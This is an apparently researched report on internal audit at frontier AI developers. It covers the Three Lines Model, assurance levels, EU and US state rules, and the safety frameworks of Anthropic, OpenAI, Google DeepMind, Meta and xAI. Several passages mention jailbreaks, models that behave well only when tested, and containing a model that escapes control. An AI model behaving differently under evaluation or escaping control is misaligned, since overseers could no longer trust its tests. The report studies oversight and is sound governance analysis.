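# Internal safety audit at frontier AI developers and the disclosure of reduced assurance

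## What internal audit is and what assurance means

An internal audit team checks whether its organisation's governance, risk management and controls work. It reports to the board rather than to the managers who run those controls. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) dates the discipline to the 1930s and describes it as standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. Internal audit is a newer idea for frontier AI developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. These developers already test their models a good deal. Internal audit is a separate check, independent of management, on the tests, the safeguards and the decisions that rest on them.

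The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional body, issues the Global Internal Audit Standards, which cover how an internal audit team organises itself, plans its work and reports. The IIA released the current edition in January 2024 and it took effect on 9 January 2025, according to riskcompliance.biz's *The IIA Celebrates the Effective Date of the Global Internal Audit Standards* (2025), a reprint of the institute's own announcement. The IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024), which lists the current definitions next to those of the 2017 edition, defines internal auditing as "an independent, objective assurance and advisory service" that helps an organisation evaluate and improve its governance, risk management and controls. Auditors might advise by helping to design a new policy, as long as they take on no management responsibility. In the current Standards, "must"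 marks an unconditional requirement and "should" marks a practice that the IIA prefers but does not require. "Should" was stronger in the 2017 edition, when the IIA expected auditors to conform unless circumstances justified a departure.

The phrase "internal audit" causes some confusion in discussions of AI because it has two meanings, which Schuett (2024) distinguishes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. In corporate governance, it names a specific function that sits outside senior management and gives the board independent assurance about the organisation's risk management. Elsewhere, it often means any audit carried out by a company's own people rather than a third party. An engineer who checks a colleague's model for bias has done an internal audit in this looser sense, even if the board is never told about it.

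The loose sense of "internal audit" also varies with how "internal" is defined. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Schuett counts it as an external auditor because it sits outside both companies, while noting that METR does not call itself an auditor. Under a rival definition, an auditor that has a contract with the company is internal, so METR would count as internal. Only the function that reports to the board is meant to be independent of management, so "internal audit function" is the safer name for it.

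### The three lines

The Three Lines Model is the usual way to describe who does what. In *IIA Issues Important Update to Three Lines Model* (2020), the IIA presented it as the successor to the older "Three Lines of Defense", reasoning that risk decisions are as much about seizing opportunities as about defence.

A single safeguard can illustrate the three lines model. Suppose a developer sells access to a chatbot and uses a classifier, a smaller program, to screen each conversation and block requests for help with making biological weapons. The first line is the engineering team that builds, tunes and runs the classifier. The IIA leaves responsibility for managing the risk with this team, however many specialists support it. The second line is the risk team, which supports and challenges the engineers. It sets the highest acceptable rate of missed requests, monitors the actual rate, and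 objects when someone wants to loosen the filter because customers complain of false alarms. The third line is internal audit, which tests whether the classifier catches what the engineers claim it catches and whether the risk team's objections have ever stopped a change. The auditors don't build the classifier or set its thresholds.

These lines are roles rather than departments, so one person may hold both a first-line and a second-line role, which is probably common in a young company. The third line, however, must be kept separate from the other two. A risk team may have direct access to the board, but its work feeds into management's decisions, so the IIA holds that second-line roles are never fully independent of management. This matters for AI developers because some of their most adversarial teams look like auditors. Schuett mentions a team at Anthropic with a mandate to show by experiment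 how the company's alignment strategies, its methods for making models behave as intended, could fail. That work is valuable, but the team belongs to the second line if it answers to research management.

Independence, as the IIA uses the term, requires that auditors be accountable to the board, have free access to the people, resources and data they need, and plan and carry out their work without interference. It also requires that they do not make management's decisions or give assurance on anything they run or recently ran. If a developer asked its head of audit to take charge of compliance with the company's safety framework (its published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models), the board would need a qualified outsider to audit that area.

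Boards need internal audit because non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they would like to hear. Schuett describes this as a principal-agent problem, since the board is legally responsible for overseeing risk but has worse information than the executives who manage it. He says a board should get two reports. The chief risk officer, the executive in charge of risk management, tells the board how large the risks are. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that account, which may, for instance, rest on a flawed method. Schuett acknowledges that the Three Lines Model has critics, but most listed companies use it, and he knows of no risk management system that is more carefully worked out.

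The chief audit executive is the person who leads the internal audit function, whatever their job title. The board is the highest governing body or a committee to which it delegates oversight, often an audit committee. If an organisation has several governing bodies, the IIA uses "board" for whichever gives the audit function its authority. This could matter at developers with unusual structures, such as Anthropic, where a separate trust can elect and remove some of the directors. The mandate is the function's authority, role and responsibilities, which come from the board, the law or both. The charter is the formal document that records the mandate, the function's place in the organisation, its reporting lines, and the scope and types of its work.

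A single audit is called an engagement. The auditors set its objectives and its criteria, which describe what they expect to find. A finding is a gap between the criteria and what they actually find. For example, if the developer's safety framework requires a fresh test of the classifier after every model update, and the auditors discover that three of the last ten updates went out without one, that is a finding. The engagement conclusion is the auditors' judgement on all the findings taken together, and the IIA wants it to indicate whether performance was satisfactory.

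### One safeguard and four kinds of check

Developers already commission many checks that are easily mistaken for internal audit. For example, someone running a model evaluation on the same classifier would feed it a fixed set of, say, 1,000 dangerous requests and count how many get through. The result applies to one version of one system on one day. It also becomes outdated. Gomez and colleagues judge that assurance about a model's behaviour decays faster than assurance about the systems or the governance around it, because jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards) keep improving.

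A red team attacks the classifier as an adversary would, without a fixed list of requests. The developer learns more from a successful attack, which reveals a vulnerability, than from a failed one, since a more patient attacker might have succeeded.

An external auditor is from outside the company and checks part of it against criteria set in advance, such as a security standard. For the classifier, that could mean confirming that only authorised staff can change its settings. Outsiders are more independent than any employee, and Schuett treats them as a necessary complement to internal audit because senior managers can capture an in-house team. But outsiders tend to see less of the company. Gomez and colleagues point out that companies design internal audit to have unrestricted access to internal information, which allows deeper and more continuous work than most outside checks, although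 a company may outsource part or all of the function.

Internal auditors would take the evaluation score, the red team's report and the external certificate as evidence, and then examine the arrangements behind them. They would ask whether the people who chose the 1,000 requests also had a stake in a launch that depended on the score, whether anyone responds when the classifier raises an alert at three in the morning, whether an executive can switch the filter off on release day, and whether the board would find out. Gomez and colleagues sort such questions into three layers: the behaviour of the model, the technical and organisational systems around it, and the governance that authorises and constrains its use. The classifier is relevant to all three. It also has limits that testing at the model layer cannot fix, since a thief who steals the model's weights, the numerical parameters that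 make it work, can run the model without any classifier.

Internal audit can use some of the same techniques as other safety and security testing. Schuett suggests that auditors with enough technical skill could run their own tests for deceptive behaviour in models, or hire a red team to probe the company's security. The work is internal audit if its purpose is to tell the board whether the controls are adequate and effective.

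The Standards also require the chief audit executive to bring the various reports together by coordinating with other providers of assurance and considering whether to rely on their work. Without coordination, a board can suffer from what researchers call assurance fatigue, with many reports to read and some important control that nobody examined.

Schuett argues that developers should have an internal audit function because their existing checks are weak. Developers may never test for some dangerous capability, laboratory scores can be a poor guide to real use, and the people running evaluations are often the people who built the model and want to release it. Most evaluations also record what a model does without explaining why, so they would be misleading if a model learned to behave well only when tested. Safety frameworks are vulnerable too, because pausing development is so expensive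 that those involved have strong incentives to find the safeguards adequate. Auditors could look for all of these failures, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers who do not want to take sensitive information outside the company. Schuett grants that auditors add friction, that management may capture them, and that few people know both auditing and AI, but he thinks developers should still create the function and set it up carefully. His evidence is indirect. Studies from other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but when he wrote, no AI developer seemed, on public information, to have such a function to study. This is a decent argument for trying a well-established practice in a new industry, but it gives no estimate of how much risk the practice would remove. Schuett himself would not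 rely on developers to adopt it voluntarily.

### Reasonable, limited and reduced assurance

An audit gives the board assurance. The IIA defines assurance as a statement that aims to raise stakeholders' confidence about governance, risk management or controls, judged against established criteria. Assurance about the classifier does not make it safer unless somebody acts on it. The IIA allows internal auditors to give either limited or reasonable assurance, depending on the nature, timing and extent of their procedures, but its glossary defines neither term.

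The definitions come from the rules for external practitioners. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets standards for professional accountants, and its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) governs assurance on a wide range of subjects other than historical financial information. For example, *Assurance opinions on ESG metrics under ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, guidance from the accountancy body ICAEW, applies the standard to companies' environmental and social figures. An internal audit function can borrow the definitions without claiming to follow the standard, which also sets conditions on ethics and quality control.

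Both definitions rest on engagement risk, the risk that the practitioner gives an inappropriate conclusion when the information under examination is materially wrong. IAASB divides this risk into three parts. For a developer's claim that its classifier meets the safety framework, inherent risk is how prone the claim is to error before anyone checks it. Control risk is the chance that the developer's own checks fail to prevent an error or catch it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditors' procedures also miss the error. The auditors can directly influence only detection risk, by doing more or better work. IAASB treats assessing these risks as a matter of judgement rather than precise measurement.

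In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces engagement risk to an acceptably low level and states a positive opinion. For the classifier, the opinion might read: "In our opinion, the classifier operated from January to June, in all material respects, as the safety framework requires." In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk of being wrong, so the conclusion is weaker and stated negatively: "On the work we did, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the classifier departed materially from the safety framework." A hurried reader could think either statement means the classifier passed. The second means that the auditors did some checking and found no serious problem, so its value to the board depends heavily on how thorough the checking was.

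How thoroughly auditors check in a limited assurance engagement can vary a great deal. At minimum, IAASB requires limited assurance to raise readers' confidence to a degree that is clearly more than inconsequential, and at most it falls just short of reasonable assurance. Because this range is so wide, IAASB expects a limited assurance report to describe the work in more detail than a reasonable assurance report would and to identify the work's limits. The auditors may even list procedures they skipped that a reasonable assurance engagement would normally include. They cannot use looser criteria, however, because criteria that are unsuitable for one level of assurance are also unsuitable for the other.

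Reasonable assurance is less than certainty because auditors test samples, controls have inherent limits, and much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Auditing a classifier is harder still, because attackers may later try something that was not in any sample. The IAASB also observes that when a wrong conclusion would have grave enough consequences for the people relying on it, only reasonable assurance may be meaningful to them. It was not writing about AI, but the observation seems to apply to a safeguard against biological weapons.

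The level of assurance is also separate from whether the auditors' conclusion is favorable. Auditors can have reasonable assurance that a control does not work, and a board would much prefer that finding to a vague reassurance.

"Reduced assurance" here means that the board gets less assurance than the approved audit plan was meant to provide, because the auditors ran short of people, time or access. It is not a category in either set of standards, and it differs from limited assurance, which is a level that auditors can choose in advance and plan their procedures around. If a team plans eight audits, all at reasonable assurance, but loses two people and completes only five, each of the five conclusions may still give reasonable assurance. The board's overall assurance is reduced because it has nothing new from its auditors on the other three subjects. Assurance is also reduced if the team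 completes all eight audits but never gets the classifier's logs, and so can give only a limited assurance conclusion where it had planned a reasonable assurance one.

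## What the rules require and what developers have in place

Few of the rules that apply to frontier AI developers mention internal audit. The European Union's code of practice does, but signing it is voluntary and its wording allows other arrangements. American state laws require "internal governance" or outside auditors. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Developers have therefore designed most of their own arrangements, and outsiders can see only the parts that developers publish.

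### The European code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are capable enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning serious harm on a large scale. They must assess and reduce that risk. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Act doesn't require an internal audit function. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which independent experts drafted at the Commission's invitation. A developer can sign the Code and rely on it to show that it complies with the Act, or show compliance some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that covers assurance, and Meta refused to sign.

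Commitment 8 of that chapter covers who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. It separates overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance, which is roughly the Three Lines Model with the board on top. Whoever is responsible for assurance provides "internal and, as appropriate, external assurance" about whether the developer's risk processes are adequate, either to the board in its supervisory role or to another suitable independent body. The Code lists "a Chief Audit Executive, a Head of Internal Audit, or a relevant sub-committee" as examples of who might hold this responsibility. Whoever holds it should have the support of "an internal audit function, or equivalent", and of outside assurance where appropriate.

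That comes close to requiring internal audit of AI safety, but developers could avoid it in several ways. The words "or equivalent" could cover a compliance team. A sub-committee could hold the responsibility, although directors who meet a few times a year could not realistically test a classifier themselves. The commitment also includes internal assurance providers among the levels of the organisation that share responsibility, but only "if available", and all its requirements depend on what is appropriate to the risks. So a developer with no chief audit executive could argue in good faith that it complies. This would be much harder to argue if nobody gave the board any assurance, or if the only person who did so also ran the risk process.

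Commitment 8 also requires signatories to give the people responsible for systemic risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. A signatory whose audit team lacks the means to finish its work may therefore have a compliance problem in Europe.

The safety framework that signatories send to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, must describe how they have divided these responsibilities. Signatories have to publish only a summary of the framework, and only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A developer could therefore have given the AI Office the name of its chief audit executive without making it public.

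### American state laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover the company's "internal governance practices" for ensuring that it carries out its own processes. The law does not specify those practices, so an internal audit function would qualify, and it seems that a compliance officer or a committee of executives would too. The framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, but this does not require the developer to hire an auditor.

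SB 53 creates one regular route to the board. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report serious safety concerns, and must pass the reports and the company's responses to officers and directors at least every quarter. The board then hears about problems that somebody has noticed and was willing to report, while auditors would also look for problems that nobody has reported.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely follows the California law. It requires a published framework and internal governance practices, but not internal audit.

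Illinois has gone further on external audit. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent third-party audits of their compliance and publish summaries. AVERI, which promotes outside audits of frontier AI, endorsed the bill. Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026. AVERI argued in its founding paper that credible audits depend on deep and secure access to information that companies don't publish.

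An outside compliance audit checks whether the developer met its obligations, so it doesn't replace an internal audit function. A developer with modest obligations could pass while its board remained badly informed about risk. The outside audit is also more than a year away. Still, the Illinois law may do more for internal audit than the California one, because a company that expects outsiders to review its records, and a summary of their findings to be published, has good reason to have someone in-house review them first.

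The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is not binding. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An internal audit function would fit among these measures, but the signatories could meet all three without one.

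### The stock exchanges

The New York Stock Exchange requires every listed company to have an internal audit function that gives management and the audit committee continuing assessments of risk management and internal control. The purpose is to protect shareholders, who can lose money when a company's accounts or controls are bad. Newly listed companies have a year to set up the function. Companies may outsource the work, but not to the firm that audits their accounts. Nasdaq proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it after objections over cost.

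The difference between the two exchanges matters because Meta and Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, trade on Nasdaq and Anthropic intends to. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for a public share offering, on 26 October 2026. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* gives Nasdaq as the planned exchange and the week before Thanksgiving as the earliest date for trading. As a listed company, Anthropic would need an independent audit committee under American securities rules, and its managers would eventually have to report on their controls over financial reporting. Many companies build an internal audit team to help with this, but Nasdaq wouldn't require Anthropic to have one.

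Even under the New York rule, a company could have twenty internal auditors working only on revenue and payroll, and nobody checking whether its safeguard against biological weapons works. For AI safety, whether a company has an internal audit function matters less than whether safety is in that function's audit universe, the list of everything it could audit.

### Anthropic

All five developers covered here have published safety frameworks and are among the twelve companies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Information of this kind ages quickly. METR's entry for Anthropic is version 2.2 of the company's policy, and Anthropic has issued five versions since. A published framework is also only partial evidence of what a company has in place. A framework that mentions an internal audit function shows only that the developer claims to have one, and a developer whose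 framework mentions none may still have one that it describes elsewhere or has not disclosed.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, does not mention an internal audit function, a chief audit executive or an audit plan. Anthropic deliberately limits the policy to its most central measures against catastrophic risk and covers legal requirements, such as those of SB 53, in separate compliance documents, so the omission is not strong evidence that Anthropic has no internal audit function. The safest conclusion is that its main safety policy neither discloses one nor depends on one.

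The policy depends on the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for seeing that Anthropic carries it out. The officer proposes changes to the policy, decides how to interpret it, approves the development and release of models, checks major contracts for consistency with it, makes sure the work has enough resources, and receives reports of noncompliance. The officer and the chief executive also give final approval to the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. These reports describe the dangers of its models, its measures against those dangers, and its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the remaining risk.

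This is a management job with a great deal of authority, which disqualifies it as audit. An officer who approved a model's release cannot give the board an independent view of whether the release followed the policy. Someone else would have to do that, and the policy doesn't create a permanent post for that person.

Anthropic's own experts draft each Risk Report, and colleagues comment on it with instructions to look for weak methods and gaps in the evidence. Once the chief executive and the officer have approved the report, they send it to the board with their decisions and the internal comments. Including the comments is good practice because it lets directors see objections that management overrode. But the directors usually receive all of this after the decision. Their explicit approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a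 model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose much the same danger.

Anthropic's policy also requires each Risk Report to disclose notable cases in which the company's safeguards departed from what the previous report described, even temporarily, and any goals it missed in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of planned safety improvements. A board can learn a lot from these disclosures, but the people who compile them answer to the people whose failures are being disclosed, and the policy does not assign anyone to check that the disclosures are complete.

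Staff who suspect a breach of the policy can report it, anonymously if they wish. Possible recipients include the officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and protect the person who reported. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unfounded ones, and prompt notice of any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic "may" also tell the public about such a breach. In a March notice, Anthropic (2026) says it has widened the reporting channels and given staff a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

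This part of the policy most resembles an audit function's reporting line to the board, and it is fairly well designed. An employee can bypass the officer, and the directors see the complaints that management dismissed. But it still depends on somebody noticing the problem. If a monitoring system has silently stopped recording a tenth of the company's internal model use, there may be no employee who knows enough to complain.

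Anthropic's policy has two brief commitments that deal directly with checking compliance. First, Anthropic will "regularly" review its own implementation of the policy. The policy doesn't specify who does this, how, or who sees the result, so the review could be anything from a real internal audit to a short meeting. Such a review can still be useful, since one in 2024 found several lapses, which Anthropic published. Second, Anthropic will hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This check excludes substantive outcomes, so the reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report reached the board but would have no mandate to assess whether the report was right.

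Anthropic's older security plans use the word "audit" in its looser sense. In October 2024 the company described non-binding plans for an Executive Risk Council, which would oversee its security programmes and periodically review whether they met their obligations, and for regular audits of its cloud systems. An executive-sponsored council belongs to the second line, and engineers who check cloud settings belong to the first or second.

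### Anthropic's Trust and its power to call in reviewers

Anthropic also has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Version 3.2 of the policy, from 29 April 2026, gave the Trust the right to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. It also required regular briefings of the trustees. Versions 3.3 and 3.4 kept these powers. The Trust may ask for a review of the whole report or some sections, and the review may be public or private.

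This is a significant addition because Anthropic otherwise has to commission a full external review only when two conditions are met. The report must cover a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research, and the public version must leave out so much that an outside safety researcher couldn't properly judge the conclusions. The reviewers need experience with dangerous capabilities, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic gives them a copy of the report, removing only what the law or its legal rights require, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Since version 3.4, reviewers can divide a report among themselves as long as at least one examines each part. That version also narrowed the internal audience for the unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to a promised minimum of 200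 employees.

In an external review of this kind, the reviewers check a report's reasoning. They judge whether it contains enough information, whether its analysis holds up and whether they disagree with its main claims. Suppose a Risk Report states that nobody can reach the model's weights without a second person's approval. A reviewer would consider whether that protects well enough against a corrupt employee, while an auditor would sample last quarter's access records to see whether the second approval was given. Anthropic fairly calls external review an experiment, but even if it is very successful, the auditor's work would still need to be done. The company has separately promised to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer.

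The Trust could also give a chief audit executive at Anthropic more protection than most have. According to International Business Times, the trustees can generally elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of the company's board after the listing. If Anthropic created an internal audit function that reported to the board, the executive would answer mostly to directors whom neither the founders nor the investors had picked.

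The strength of this protection is open to dispute. The founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Public shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), so they won't be a counterweight. An audit leader who clashed with the founders over a release would need the Trust's directors to stand up to the founders, and nobody knows yet whether they would.

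### OpenAI

Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff examines the evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions and demand information from management, and the board can reverse a decision. Employees can report suspected breaches through a general policy on raising concerns, and OpenAI commits to investigating these reports.

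The advisory group is a second-line body, since it advises management. The Safety and Security Committee is well placed to receive audit reports, and its power to demand information is similar to that of many audit committees. But the framework doesn't provide for staff who work for the committee, test the safeguards and tell it how far to trust the advisory group. When the committee asks questions, it relies on management for the answers. OpenAI may have an internal audit function that does some of this work, but Version 2 of the framework doesn't name one.

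OpenAI's structure also complicates the choice of board. Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the for-profit company, and each has its own board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics of the company, counts only two of the Foundation's eleven directors who don't also sit on the company's board. They are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on 9 September 2026. The agreement had given the Foundation a year to add one such director, and Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline.

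The critics call this overlap a conflict of interest, because the same people must put the mission first in one role and face pressure to increase investors' returns in the other. OpenAI could answer that a shared board is better informed. The overlap would create a practical difficulty for an internal auditor, because a finding that a launch had gone ahead on thin evidence would go to the nonprofit's directors, most of whom also have duties to the company that launched. It would be better to send such a finding to the committee that Kolter chairs than to either full board.

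### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, are public companies, and each has a corporate internal audit function overseen by a board audit committee. But Meta's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks don't show that these auditors examine frontier AI safety.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm, and leaves internal governance bodies to decide whether the company's response is adequate. The February 2025 version gave the AGI Safety Council, a group inside Google DeepMind, as one example. Such councils decide or advise on whether a model may go ahead, so an auditor would examine their work too. Alphabet's internal auditors could begin doing so as soon as their audit committee approved it. They already have a charter, trained staff and an established line to the directors, which a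 new team at a younger company would lack, but they would probably need to hire people who understand model evaluations.

The February 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework relies on internal and outside researchers to assess a model and on senior decision-makers to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It gives internal audit no role in checking those judgements. Meta did not sign the European Code, so it has not promised under Commitment 8 to make anyone responsible for assurance. The AI Act still applies to any model with systemic risk that Meta offers in Europe, and SB 53 requires Meta to have internal governance practices of some kind.

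xAI's Risk Management Framework, in its version of August 2025, provides for risk owners, people with responsibility for particular risks. Owning a risk is first-line work. It is a sensible thing to assign, but an owner who reports that the risk is under control is marking their own homework. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, which raised about $86 billion in a share offering in June 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. The directors who would receive any audit of xAI's models therefore oversee a rocket and satellite business as well. A listed parent of that size makes some form of corporate internal audit likely. It says little about whether anyone independent of management checks xAI's safety framework, although xAI did sign the chapter of the European Code that asks for this.

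### GuideLight's grades and what they measure

GuideLight AI Standards, a non-profit founded by former OpenAI employees Steven Adler and Page Hedley, graded the five developers in August 2026 on six practices from its own standard for keeping AI systems under control. La Nación's *De OpenAI a Meta* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall, Google a D+, xAI a D- and Meta an F. Google got some credit for having a plan but lost points because it had not yet put its latest safety plans into effect. GuideLight found few concrete plans at xAI or Meta.

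The practices include logging and monitoring what AI systems do inside the company, suspending the systems when suspicious behaviour increases, and having independent parties verify the controls and publish the results. This last practice overlaps with assurance, but outsiders carry it out. The grades do not measure internal audit, and a developer could raise its grade considerably without creating an audit function.

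Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), an Italian article that relays TechCrunch's reporting, ranks the developers differently, with OpenAI first at 3 out of 5 and Anthropic and Meta last. The two accounts are probably compatible, because the 3 out of 5 appears to cover only one practice, having a plan to contain a model that escapes control, while the letter grades combine all six. OpenAI did best on that practice because it had repeatedly suspended work after safety incidents and described what it would do before restarting, although it had no formal published plan for the next incident.

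The main objection to GuideLight's results is that it used only public material. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company does have a process for restricting a model's permissions, suspending work or taking the model offline, and has used it. In OpenAI's view, the assessment doesn't capture everything the company does. GuideLight concedes part of this in its method, which doesn't treat the absence of a public document as proof that a company has no internal measures.

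Developers are right to object that they are graded on what they publish, and this limits what anyone should infer from an F. Meta may have better controls than it has described. But the objection doesn't justify a higher grade, because the only evidence of unpublished controls is the developer's word. A process that OpenAI has used is better evidence than one that exists only on paper, but an outsider can't tell whether it worked quickly, whether staff followed it each time, or whether some incidents occurred in which nobody used it. Internal auditors ordinarily check these things. The objection would be more convincing if a developer could show that an independent function had checked them and reported the findings to the board.

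The table lists the arrangements in the framework versions discussed above. "None named" means that the framework names no internal audit function, though the developer may still have one.

| Developer | Who applies or checks the safety framework | Who receives their reports or advice | Internal audit of safety | GuideLight's overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer; a third party checks procedure about once a year | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust receive Risk Reports; board receives quarterly noncompliance updates | None named in version 3.4 (July 2026) | C+ |
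| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive; the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions | None named in Version 2 (April 2025) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies, such as the AGI Safety Council | Google's management | Alphabet has a corporate function; no disclosed role in the framework | D+ |
| Meta | Internal and outside researchers | Senior decision-makers | Meta has a corporate function; no disclosed role in the framework | F |
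| xAI | Risk owners | No reporting line to the board named | None named in the version of August 2025 | D- |

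## Turning a list of risks into an audit plan

When a developer adds safety to its audit universe, its auditors have more to examine than they can cover in a year, so they must choose. Some audit teams rotate through the departments, which gives the payroll office as much attention as the team guarding the model weights. Risk-based auditors spend most of their time where the remaining risk is largest. Gomez and colleagues divide risk-based planning into five stages and illustrate each with invented examples from an AI developer.

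### The five stages

The auditors start by finding out what the company is trying to achieve, how it makes decisions and how much risk its board will accept. Most of this is in strategic plans, board papers, the safety framework and regulatory filings. The IIA's *Developing a Risk-Based Internal Audit Plan* (2025) recommends a similar process for organisations of any kind but does not require it. The IIA also recommends informal conversation, because employees who know an auditor may mention a worry they would not raise in a formal meeting.

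In the second stage, the auditors draw up a risk register, which is a list of risks with a rating for each. Three of the five risks in the sample register from Gomez and colleagues share the highest rating, 15: a catastrophic cyberattack by outsiders using the model, theft of the model's weights by a state, and help with developing weapons such as biological ones. An evaluation that misses a dangerous capability is rated 10, and misuse of an unreleased model inside the company is rated 8. The register also has a column for the date of the last assessment, which is blank for three of the risks, including the weapons risk. In a real register, auditors would have good reason to start with a risk that was rated 15 and had no assessment date.

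At many developers, the risk team will already maintain a risk register. The IIA advises auditors to rely on it only after they have reviewed it and concluded that the company's risk management works. The Chartered IIA's *Risk assessments and prioritisation of internal audit work*, guidance for financial firms, similarly says that managers' views should inform but not determine the auditors' view.

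Auditors distinguish inherent risk, which is the risk before management does anything about it, from residual risk, which is what remains afterwards. Managers tend to think about residual risk, so a security manager who trusts the company's access controls will rate theft of the weights as unlikely. If the auditors copy that rating, they may put off auditing the access controls because they assume the controls work, which only the audit could confirm. It seems safer to ignore a control when rating risks until somebody independent has tested it, even though this makes nearly everything look dangerous in the first year.

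The third stage is to build the audit universe. Gomez and colleagues suggest tracing how each risk could turn into harm, step by step, and marking the points where a control could stop it. For misuse of a model in cyberattacks they find five such points:

- the evaluation that should reveal the capability before release
- the classifier that should block dangerous requests
- the monitoring that should detect misuse after release
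- the incident team that should contain it
- the decision to release the model at all

Each of these becomes an auditable unit, and one unit may protect against several risks, as the incident team does.

According to the IIA, auditable units can also be processes, systems, legal entities, supply chains or outside firms that the company has a right to audit. Some organisations check the finished list for gaps by comparing it with their organisation chart and personnel records. That comparison could reveal a forgotten team, but probably not a control that no team owns. Tracing the path from risk to harm is better at finding such controls.

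The fourth stage is the audit plan. It specifies which units the auditors will examine, when, for how many days and why. In the sample plan from Gomez and colleagues, the auditors spend 100 days on cyber capability evaluations in the first quarter, 100 on the classifier in the second and 80 on incident response in the third. These are auditor-days, so two auditors working for a week use ten.

In the fifth stage, the auditors carry out the audit and report their findings. They ask whether each control would manage the risk if it worked as intended, and then whether it works that way in practice. In one sample finding, the company's incident logging ran on schedule, but investigators could not reconstruct what had happened because routine deletion had already removed too much of the conversations. The auditors recommend keeping flagged conversations for longer, perhaps 90 days. A named manager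 takes responsibility for the change, and the auditors later need evidence that it was made.

### What Standard 9.4 requires

Standard 9.4 of the Global Internal Audit Standards governs the audit plan. The chief audit executive must base the plan on a documented assessment of the organisation's strategies, objectives and risks, carried out at least once a year with input from the board and senior management. The plan must identify the people, money and technology it needs, and it must change promptly when the organisation or its risks change. The Port of Los Angeles reproduces these requirements in the papers for its own audit plan.

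A developer's auditors must also consider whether the plan should cover information technology governance, fraud, compliance and ethics programmes, and other high-risk areas, even if they want to focus on AI safety.

Standard 9.4 contains no scoring formula and no fixed interval between audits, so a developer could comply with it while ranking risks poorly. The main protection is that the chief audit executive must tell the board and senior management about the plan's limits, including the effect of any resource shortage on coverage, any restriction on scope or access, and the reason for omitting an assurance engagement in a high-risk area. Directors may not be able to judge a scoring formula, but they can use this information to ask, for example, why no audit of model-weight security is planned this year. The board must also approve the plan and any significant change to it.

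### Model, system and governance audits

The three layers Gomez and colleagues use to sort audit questions also help with planning, because an audit's cost and how long its findings stay valid depend on the layer.

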